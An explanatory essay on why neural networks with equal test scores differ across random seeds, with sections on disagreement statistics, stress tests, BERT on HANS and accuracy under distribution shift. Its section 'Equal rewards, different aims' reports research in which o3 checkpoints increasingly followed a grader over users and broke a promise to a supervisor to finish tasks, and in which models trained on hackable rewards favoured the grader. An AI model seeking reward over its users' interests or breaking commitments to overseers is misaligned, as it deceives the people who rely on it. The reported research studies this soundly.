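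The expected share of split cases, which one run gets right and the other gets wrong, is (2/n) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), where εᵢ is the chance that a run gets case i wrong. Cases that roughly half the runs get right therefore contribute most. Wang explains the 90 split questions in 1,000 by modeling difficulty with a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, a standard U-shaped distribution that puts most questions near 0 or 1. At 90% accuracy, its variance is 0.045. Adding the square of the average error rate, ε² = 0.01, gives 0.055, or 55 shared errors in 1,000 questions.

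### Telling a real difference from a change of seed

A more useful baseline is the disagreement between repeated runs of the same training procedure. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement for BERT, an early language model that comes in several sizes. They pretrained each size from scratch with ten random seeds and fine-tuned each result with five more, which gave 50 networks per size for each task. On MNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, two networks of the medium-large size, BERT-base, that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of answers, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

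This makes it risky to compare one network of each size. BERT-large was right and BERT-base wrong on 7% of the cases, and the reverse was true on 4.5%. A change of seed could account for most of that 4.5%, so the result doesn't show that the larger model is worse at those cases.

Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated the share of runs at each size that got each case right. Even with 50 runs, some gaps between these shares will be due to luck. To estimate how many, they formed two mixed groups, each containing half the small networks and half the large ones. Both groups have the same expected accuracy on every case, so any gap between them is luck. BERT-mini, the smallest version, led BERT-large by at least 40 points on 4.22% of cases. Between the mixed groups, leads this large appeared on 0.35% of cases. BERT-mini is therefore truly better on at least about 4% of cases, even though its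 overall accuracy is about 10 points lower.

Some of these cases had wrong or doubtful labels. However, the researchers examined the most extreme ones by hand and judged 66% of the labels clearly correct, compared with 86% in the rest of the data. They could not find an interpretable pattern in the correctly labelled cases, so the reliable difference between the two sizes remains unexplained.

The same reasoning applies to two procedures with equal averages. Suppose a run of procedure A gets a particular case right with probability p, and a run of procedure B with probability q. The probability that the case is split is

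p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Two runs of A split the case with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). The first two terms on the right add up to the average of these two probabilities, so the last term is the extra disagreement from changing the procedure. Suppose two runs of A split 90 of 1,000 cases, two runs of B also split 90, and a run of A and a run of B split 130. The excess is 40 cases, so the average of (p − q)² is 0.04, and the procedures' chances of getting a case right typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average scores can still be equal if A is more likely to be right on some cases and B on others.

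### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Two finished networks from one procedure each have a fixed profile, so their differences on the test cases are real and repeatable. But those differences may not help predict how the networks will differ on new cases.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data). After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The best and worst were 1.4 points apart, and a few exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

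Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 training passes, there was almost no such pattern. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top quarter of networks on the first half should have led the average there by about 0.25 points, but they led by only 0.02 points on the second half. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. A developer who reran training to keep the highest scorer would have gained almost nothing on new images.

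The explanation is that errors on different images were almost independent across runs. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The run's error rate is (1/n) Σ eᵢ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so the variance of the error rate is

(1/n²) [Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where the second sum covers every pair of images once. The covariance of a pair is the probability that a run gets both wrong minus the product of the two separate probabilities. If errors are independent, every covariance is zero and only the first sum remains, leaving

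(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Jordan estimated each εᵢ from the runs and put the estimates into this formula, which gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value was 0.149. Using a separate error rate for each image matters, because assuming that all images were equally hard would have given about 0.23.

Whether a network got one image right was nearly independent of whether it got another right. For example, among 60,000 networks, 36.2% got one image right and 60.7% got a second right. If the results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

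Two of these networks can disagree on many images and still score almost the same. The predicted standard deviation implies that Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is about 210, so on average exactly one of two runs is correct on about 420 of the 10,000 images. Each run is correct on roughly half of those, so their totals typically differ by only about 20. Jordan used the small gap between predicted and observed variance to estimate that scores on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

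Independence does not hold for all neural networks. After four passes through the data, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, and seeds that scored well on one set of test cases tended to score well on another. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation on new cases was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for BERT-base, so some runs of BERT-large were better than others. Accuracy also varied more between seeds on shifted data.

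### What a preference for a subset would look like

If some training runs did better than others on a particular subset of cases, errors on that subset would tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose half of all runs get 5% of night-time photographs wrong, and the other half get 15% wrong. The average is 10%, so if errors were independent, a run would get any two of these photographs wrong with probability 0.01. The actual probability is (0.05² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.0125. The difference of 0.0025 is the covariance, which is small for a single pair but adds up over many pairs. On 1,000 such photographs, the error rate would have a standard deviation across runs of at most 0.95 percentage points if errors were independent, but about 5 points with these two types of run.

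Perfectly independent errors would therefore rule out any such preference, but Jordan's results show only approximate independence. They make a very strong preference that affects many images and appears in half the runs unlikely, because it would create more than five unusual pairs. The weaker preference in the example would not create that many, since its covariance is well below two percentage points. It would still increase the variation in overall accuracy, unless the runs that did better on night images did worse on others by an offsetting amount. In that case, neither the overall variance nor a comparison of mixed halves would reveal it. A developer who suspects such a trade-off should apply the variance formula to the subset itself.

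A developer with only two finished networks can compare their results on the split cases within a subset. Suppose 30 of the 90 split cases in the earlier example are night-time photographs, and A gets 22 of them right while B gets 8. If neither network were better at such photographs, each split case would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's test gives a probability of about 1.6% for a division at least this uneven. Because the overall scores are equal, B must get 37 of the other 60 split cases right and A 23. Applied to all 90, the test would compare 45 with 45 and show no difference in accuracy.

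The 1.6% is valid only if the developer chose the subset in advance. Someone who tries 20 unrelated subsets has roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one division this uneven by luck. It is safer to use half the cases to find a promising subset and the other half to test it.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

Two networks that each have error rate ε can disagree on up to 2ε of cases. But in 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal noticed that networks trained on separate samples of data tend to disagree on a share close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that this also roughly holds for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Measuring disagreement does not require knowing the right answers, so a developer could use it to estimate the error rate on unlabelled cases.

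Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over training runs, if the runs are collectively calibrated. This means that when a share q of runs give the same answer, that answer is right in a share q of such cases. Suppose 70% of runs label each of 100 photographs as a cat, and the rest label it as a dog. If the runs are calibrated, 70 of the photographs show cats and 30 show dogs. Two independent runs disagree on each photograph with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. On average, a run mislabels 30% of the 70 cats and 70% of the 30 dogs, which is 21 photographs of each, so the error rate is also 42%. The same holds for any value of q, so the two rates are equal over the whole dataset.

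The error rate and the disagreement rate need not be equal for individual images. Some images have more error than disagreement, such as one that every run gets wrong in the same way, and others have less. Calibration makes these differences cancel. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two overall rates is at most a measure of calibration error that Jiang and colleagues define. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 10,000 training images, networks with different random starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Networks that also trained on different data had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

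By this result, two calibrated runs with 90% accuracy should disagree on about 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example, so that much disagreement is no reason to think that they solve the task differently. With two possible answers, the expected share of split cases equals ε, and the variance formula simplifies to ε/(2n) for fully trained networks with independent errors. Jordan tested the simplified formula on 511 two-way classification tasks made by grouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it closely matched the observed variation. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the formula gives a standard deviation of about seven cases, so two runs can differ slightly in the number they get right and still count as equal.

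The main difficulty is that calibration sometimes fails, and developers can't check it without labels. In Zhou and colleagues' BoolQ runs, the networks were wrong on 15% of questions but disagreed on only 5%, possibly because they all began from the same pretrained network. Shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the BERT-base networks that Zhong and colleagues pretrained separately were wrong on about 19% of MNLI cases and disagreed on about 11%. Estimating error from disagreement would have made the networks look much more accurate than they were on both tasks.

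### Models that sample their answers

Most language models choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities. The same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, can therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. If its chance of success is 50%, two attempts will differ in correctness half the time. Before attributing disagreement between two checkpoints to a difference in the checkpoints themselves, a developer should run each one twice on the same questions and measure how often its results differ.

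The formula for comparing two procedures also works here. If p and q are now the two checkpoints' chances of answering a question correctly, their expected rate of split questions is the average of their resampling rates plus the average of (p − q)². Only the second part reflects a lasting difference between them. Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that the resampling part was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from lasting differences was typically less than half that from resampling. Variance is the square of standard error, so for models with equal averages, fewer than about one in five split questions would reflect a lasting difference.

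The balance between resampling noise and lasting differences depends on how a developer runs the models. One relevant setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, resampling noise outweighed lasting differences at a temperature of 0.8, but the reverse was true at 0.2. Lowering the temperature reduces the noise but also changes the behaviour being tested. Averaging many answers to each question reduces the noise without changing the model's expected score.

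In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues showed how easily resampling can look like an effect of training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 1,023 mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. They did this with five seeds and listed the problems that each resulting model solved in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap between lists from different seeds was 0.751, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. Testing a single checkpoint twice gave an overlap of only 0.798. Resampling alone therefore reproduced (1 − 0.798)/(1 − 0.751), or about 81%, of the apparent difference between seeds.

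This figure concerns which problems fall below a threshold, not accuracy, and it comes from one small model. It depends on how many problems have a success rate near 10%, since one more correct answer can move these on or off the list. In this setting, Chakma and colleagues predict an overlap of 0.63 between repeated tests with 8 attempts per problem, and predict that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. They also found that pooling attempts worked better than dividing them into batches. A single estimate from 128 attempts gave an overlap of 0.877, while requiring a problem to count as hard in each of four batches of 32 gave 0.791.

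Changing the sampling seed normally affects each question independently, because the model samples each answer separately. A training seed changes the weights that the network uses for every question, so it can make errors on different questions correlated. Jordan found very little such correlation on CIFAR-10, but Wang reports that on one set of factual questions, changing the training seed produced more statistically significant differences than independent errors would.

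### Recent comparisons of language models

The experiments by Hacohen, Zhong, Jiang, Jordan and their colleagues date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Their mathematics applies at any size, but current models may disagree at different rates. Like the older work, recent comparisons of language models find that models share many hard cases. They also examine whether models give the same wrong answers.

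*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models and models with shared characteristics. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from another company, Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a dataset and gave the same answer to 99.87% of these. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Models with equal scores may therefore make almost the same errors even when they come from different developers.

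Some agreement on wrong answers is expected, because most models are prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to correct for this. They collected five answers per question from 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took every combination of answers in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance and divided by the largest possible excess over chance. They estimated chance agreement from the pair's two overall error rates and how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers to each question.

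Most of the agreement they found was above this baseline, but the baseline does not fully account for difficulty. It corrects for tempting answers question by question, but calculates how often both models should be wrong from their overall error rates. In the typical pair in the first table, both models are wrong on 55 of the 145 questions that at least one gets wrong, or 38%, while their overall error rates predict only 5%. Shared difficulty could explain this gap even if the models had nothing else in common. Comparing pairs with one another is therefore more informative than the size of the excess over the baseline. Tieman and Markou found that models whose open-ended writing had less structure in common, as measured by a file-compression program, also tended to share fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks.

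Retraining with new seeds can show whether a difference found by comparing individual cases persists across training runs. In a small study, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 8 billion weights to pick the true statement about an image from three options. With their original seed, increasing the training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 reduced the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%. A paired comparison of the items put the improvement between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points, which excluded zero. When they repeated the training with three new seeds, the average error rate was 3.97% with 2,000 examples and 4.03% with 2,348, so the improvement disappeared.

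The new networks had nearly equal scores and mostly agreed on which items were hard. Changing only the seed altered between 16 and 32 of the 1,000 answers. Nine networks, trained with three seeds on each of three amounts of data, made about 40 errors each, and all nine got the same 18 items wrong. The original paired comparison measured uncertainty about the choice of test items, but it could not measure the effect of the seed because it included only one seed.

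## Testing equal-scoring networks on data unlike the training data

When fully trained networks differ only in their random seed, their errors on ordinary test cases can be almost independent, so a lead that one network gains by luck tends to disappear on new cases. On data unlike the training data, networks with nearly equal ordinary scores can differ by tens of percentage points, and these differences can persist across different sets of such data. A developer can look for them with a stress test, but has to choose the test cases well and check that the scores vary more than they would by chance.

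### Building a stress test

A useful stress test changes something that the networks may rely on to different extents, which usually means separating features that go together in the training data. Inputs that are unusual in other ways may not reveal a difference. For example, the two horse detectors from earlier give the same result on any picture in which the horse shape and the grass are equally strong, however strange the rest of the picture is.

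D'Amour and colleagues describe three test designs. The easiest reuses ordinary test cases and calculates each network's results separately for subgroups, such as patients photographed with different cameras. The developer needs to know which group each case belongs to and have enough cases in each group. With 100 cases in a group and a true error rate of 10%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of three percentage points. This design can find a weakness that doesn't show in the average score, but it can't test how a network performs in situations missing from the data.

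To test networks on data unlike the training data, a developer can collect cases from a new source, such as another hospital, or alter existing ones by blurring, pixelating or adding noise. Altering cases is convenient because the labels still apply, so a pixelated photograph of a horse can keep the label "horse". But if the alteration makes the picture unrecognisable, no network can be expected to get it right, and differences between networks mean little.

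The remaining design uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, which should change the answer for some pairs but not for others. The answer should change between "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but have different meanings. To test a case where it should stay the same, D'Amour and colleagues had language models rate how similar a sentence about someone in a given occupation was to two versions of that sentence, one about a man and one about a woman. A model that rates a nurse as more similar to a woman than to a man is using a gender stereotype, and the developer can detect this without labelling any data. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference between the ratings must come from the word that changed.

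All three designs depend on the developer's guess about which features matter. Two networks that agree on one stress test may still differ on another.

### Checking that the spread is real

Equal-scoring networks almost never get exactly the same score on a stress test. To decide whether the spread in scores shows underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues check how large it is, whether ordinary scores predict it, and whether the networks differ systematically.

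The spread in accuracy needs a baseline, because small or difficult tests produce more spread by chance. If errors are independent, the earlier variance formula gives a network with error rate ε on n cases a standard deviation in accuracy of at most √(ε(1 − ε)/n). This limit is 0.3 percentage points for an error rate of 10% on 10,000 ordinary cases, and 2.2 points for an error rate of 40% on a stress test of 500 cases. The spread could therefore be about seven times as large on the stress test even if no network was better than any other.

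Some networks may do worse on a particular test just because they are slightly worse at everything, which a developer could already see from the ordinary score. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) tests this for speech-recognising language models trained with different seeds. The gap in error rates between accent groups had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for overall error left only 4% of the gap's variation between seeds. The gap between genders had a correlation of just 0.004 with overall error, so a developer could not have detected it from the overall rate alone.

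A permutation test can check whether the networks differ systematically. The developer makes a table with a row for each case and a column for each network, and marks every answer right or wrong. The developer then shuffles the marks within each row, which leaves the difficulty of every case unchanged but removes any tendency for one network to do better than another. After each of many shuffles, the developer records how much the networks' totals of right answers vary. If the original totals vary more than the totals from almost all the shuffles, some networks are better at these cases than others.

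A developer can also repeat the stress test on new cases of the same kind. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) does this for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no change to the input below a given size will alter the network's answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seeds that produced more robust networks on one test set also tended to do so on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.966 for every size of change the researchers tried. On Mars Frost, a set of images of the Martian surface, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so the differences between seeds were much less consistent across test sets.

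### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

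The 100 networks all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 ordinary held-out questions. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. All 100 were right on 6,526 questions and all were wrong on 526, so the networks did not differ in correctness on 72% of the questions.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. The simplest is to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut often works on MNLI, so a network can use it and still score well there. The shortcuts give the right answer in half of the HANS categories and the wrong one in the other half. Random guessing would score 50%.

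When the shortcuts gave the right answer, the networks did well, averaging at least 96% for each shortcut. When the word-overlap shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. McCoy and colleagues divided these sentence pairs into five types:

| Type of sentence pair | Example in which the second sentence does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
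| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
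| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The networks' scores on pairs with swapped subjects and objects varied far too much for chance to explain. Their standard deviation was 17 points, while independent errors would have produced at most about 4 points even if the test had contained only 100 such pairs. Small differences in MNLI accuracy are also an unlikely explanation, because the networks' MNLI accuracies all fell within 1.2 points of each other.

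A network that scored 0% on these pairs gave the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it relied on word overlap. The best network was right on about two-thirds, which is better than guessing but far from reliable, so none of the 100 networks had fully learned the difference between a subject and an object. Almost every network failed almost every time on passives, which shows a weakness in the training procedure but gives little reason to prefer one network to another.

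Averages can hide differences between networks on a stress test as well as on ordinary data. Another shortcut is to assume that any complete clause within a sentence is true. When this shortcut was wrong, the networks' overall accuracy ranged only from 3% to 24%, but their accuracy on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" ranged from 14% to 70%. The overall range was lower and narrower because accuracy was close to zero on most other types of sentence where the shortcut was wrong.

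McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained BERT. To reduce the variation, they suggested using networks with a stronger inductive bias or training on data that covers more kinds of sentence. Either change would make the networks more likely to learn the same solution.

### Photographs, eye scans and genes

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in several other fields. They trained ResNet-50, the image classifier described earlier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The networks' average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. The ordinary test has 50,000 images, and independent errors on that many images could produce a standard deviation of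 at most 0.22 points. Pixelation must therefore have affected some networks consistently more than others, although it wasn't designed to exploit any particular network's weakness.

They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects seen from unusual angles and in unusual places. Permutation tests found that differences in accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test were consistent with chance, which agrees with Jordan's later results on smaller images. The same kind of test found systematic differences on ObjectNet. Some networks were better at recognising objects in unfamiliar settings, but it was not possible to tell which ones from their ImageNet scores.

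In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Networks that differed only in their seed, a random number chosen during training, had similar scores on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital that bought this type of camera could therefore get better or worse results depending on the seed. Adding more ordinary test photographs would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have come from the types of camera in the training data.

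D'Amour and colleagues' study of genetic risk scores shows the same problem on a larger scale, although it did not use neural networks. They built 1,000 scores, choosing differently each time among neighbouring genetic variants, which people tend to inherit together. They ranked the scores by prediction error in the population used to build them and again by error in another population. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.135. A correlation of this size across 1,000 scores is unlikely to be chance, but the first ranking accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the second (0.135 squared). Choosing the score with the lowest error in the first population would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for use in the second.

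### Differences between language models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found some evidence that models larger than BERT settle on more similar solutions. They trained language models of several sizes with different seeds and measured how far apart the models' predicted probabilities for the next token were. At first, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. Their predictions quickly became more alike, then moved sharply apart. In larger models they slowly came together again, which never happened in smaller ones.

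Even so, models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of" than on rare words and words that carry more of the content. An average over all tokens gives common words the most weight, so it can make models look more alike than they are on a specialised subject.

Differences in pretraining can also persist after developers train models to behave in a particular way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the requests a safety-trained model refused depended far more on its pretraining run than on the mix of text used for pretraining.

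### Equal rewards, different aims

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers then judge the model by its average reward. Two models can earn the same average reward in training but behave as if they had different aims when conditions change.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained player often missed it and continued to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but its behaviour served a different goal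 from the one the developers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The term describes behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal explicitly.

More varied training solved the problem in this game. The failure became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a player trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Moving the coin slightly was enough to make the two goals earn different rewards.

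This remedy is harder to apply if the competing aim is to get a high score itself. An automated grader assigns the reward in every training case. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend will earn the same reward as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Adding new cases will separate them only if the grader makes mistakes, and those mistakes would favour the model that follows the grader.

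*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell such models apart. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. The method resembles a matched-pair test, but it changes what the model has learned instead of the input.

They begin with two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the copies cannot simply imitate an example. The researchers then give both copies the same programming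 tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use style f, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

The gap is positive when the model tends to follow the grader and negative when it tends to follow the users. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader's preference, a model that was trying to help users might infer that the users shared it. Stating the preferences in the instructions for each task would be less reliable, because models sometimes treat such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

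Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to favour the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. But the model trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this training had not fully overcome the original model's tendency to follow the grader.

They then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on some sets but small or uncertain on others. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the gap changed much less, which suggests that the later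 checkpoints had not simply become better at learning from the documents.

The researchers also tested a choice with more serious consequences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Reversing the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 at the late checkpoint and about 2 at the early one.

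Another check used two models that other researchers had trained with rewards that allowed cheating on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the methods these models used to cheat, so the results suggest that training had taught the models something more general than a few tricks.

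The o3 checkpoints came from different stages of one run, so the comparison did not hold their scores equal, and the increase might not occur in other runs. Why training might favour reward-seeking is a separate question about inductive bias. A developer could still apply the same test to two models with equal rewards. A large gap would be informative, but a gap near zero would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall the documents while working on a task. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways.

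### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

A large body of evidence seems to point the other way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. For many shifts, plotting one accuracy against the other gave almost exactly a straight line. Models were usually less accurate on shifted data, but the researchers could closely predict that accuracy from the ordinary score.

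To make the lines straight, they converted accuracies to a probit scale, which counts standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. They measured the fit with R², the share of variation the line accounts for. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of similar pictures, R² was 0.997. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where they did worst, it was 0.984. The models included neural networks and much simpler methods. Changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training usually moved it along the line.

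*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) supports this pattern and reports that when networks' accuracy on the original and shifted data follows a line, the rate at which two networks agree often follows a similar line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can use this second line to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data.

But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images used to test how well models detect breast cancer that has spread. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced but did not eliminate it.

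A simple model by Miller and colleagues helps explain both the lines and the exceptions. Suppose inputs belong to two classes, centred at μ and −μ, with random variation of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier looks at the inputs along a direction θ of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. Now suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes σ to γσ. The new accuracy, acc′, is related to the old accuracy, acc, by

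Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

The first term on the right is a straight line. For example, with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 90% becomes about 81.5% on shifted data. The second term differs between classifiers, but with many dimensions it is usually tiny, because a random direction Δ is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen in advance. When it is tiny, equal-scoring classifiers have almost equal accuracy on the shifted data.

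The second term can be large if the shift is related to how the classifiers differ. In the random-feature proof described earlier, D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift using one network's weights, which makes θ·Δ large for that network and small for the other. Real shifts can unintentionally have a similar effect. Hospitals stain and image tissue differently, so networks that differ in how much they rely on colour could get very different results at a new hospital. The HANS sentences separate word overlap from grammar, and networks that score equally on MNLI may differ in how much they depend on each.

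### How a close trend can hide a wide spread

Part of the apparent conflict comes from which models the researchers compare. Suppose accuracy on shifted data is y = a + bx + e, where x is ordinary accuracy and e is the part that differs between networks with the same x. If e is unrelated to x, then

R² = b² Var(x) / (b² Var(x) + Var(e)).

R² depends on how much the models' ordinary accuracies vary, as well as on how closely each model follows the line. Suppose b = 1 and e has a standard deviation of 2 points. If ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100/104, or 96%. If a developer compares only networks whose ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, R² falls to about 0.25%, even though the line and the spread around it are the same. For two networks with identical ordinary scores, the difference in accuracy on shifted data would have a standard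 deviation of about 2.8 points, and the line would not help the developer choose between them.

This arithmetic does not explain all the lines that Miller and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.997. If the line's predictions of shifted accuracy have a standard deviation of 10 points, e has a standard deviation of only about half a point. Most of their plots show individual networks rather than averages over seeds, so equal-scoring networks did perform similarly on CIFAR-10.2. On photographs of wildlife from unfamiliar cameras, however, R² was only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. With the same spread in predictions, e would have a standard deviation of more than 9 points.

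The choice of models can also hide cases in which higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. A previous large study had found no such cases. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for them in Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same pretrained network, those with higher ordinary accuracy were often less accurate on data from the new hospital.

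When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes and combined all the pretrained networks, this pattern disappeared. The plot instead showed a nearly vertical line, meaning that the networks had similar accuracy on ordinary data but very different accuracy on shifted data. They describe a vertical line as a sign of underspecification. A downward slope is a different problem, because a developer who chooses the highest ordinary score will tend to choose a worse network for the new conditions.

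A downward slope can appear when a feature helps on ordinary data but misleads on shifted data. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a network that relies heavily on the background will score well on similar photographs and badly on waterbirds on land. Teney and colleagues found downward trends to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including one built around this bird problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can also reverse the usual upward trend.

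A developer therefore can't tell from a published trend whether two particular networks will perform equally well after a shift, but can measure this by training several networks with different seeds and testing them all on the shifted data. If their accuracies vary no more than independent errors would allow, the ordinary score may be a good enough guide for that shift. If they vary much more, as they did on HANS and on pixelated photographs, networks that score the same on ordinary data can't be used interchangeably.

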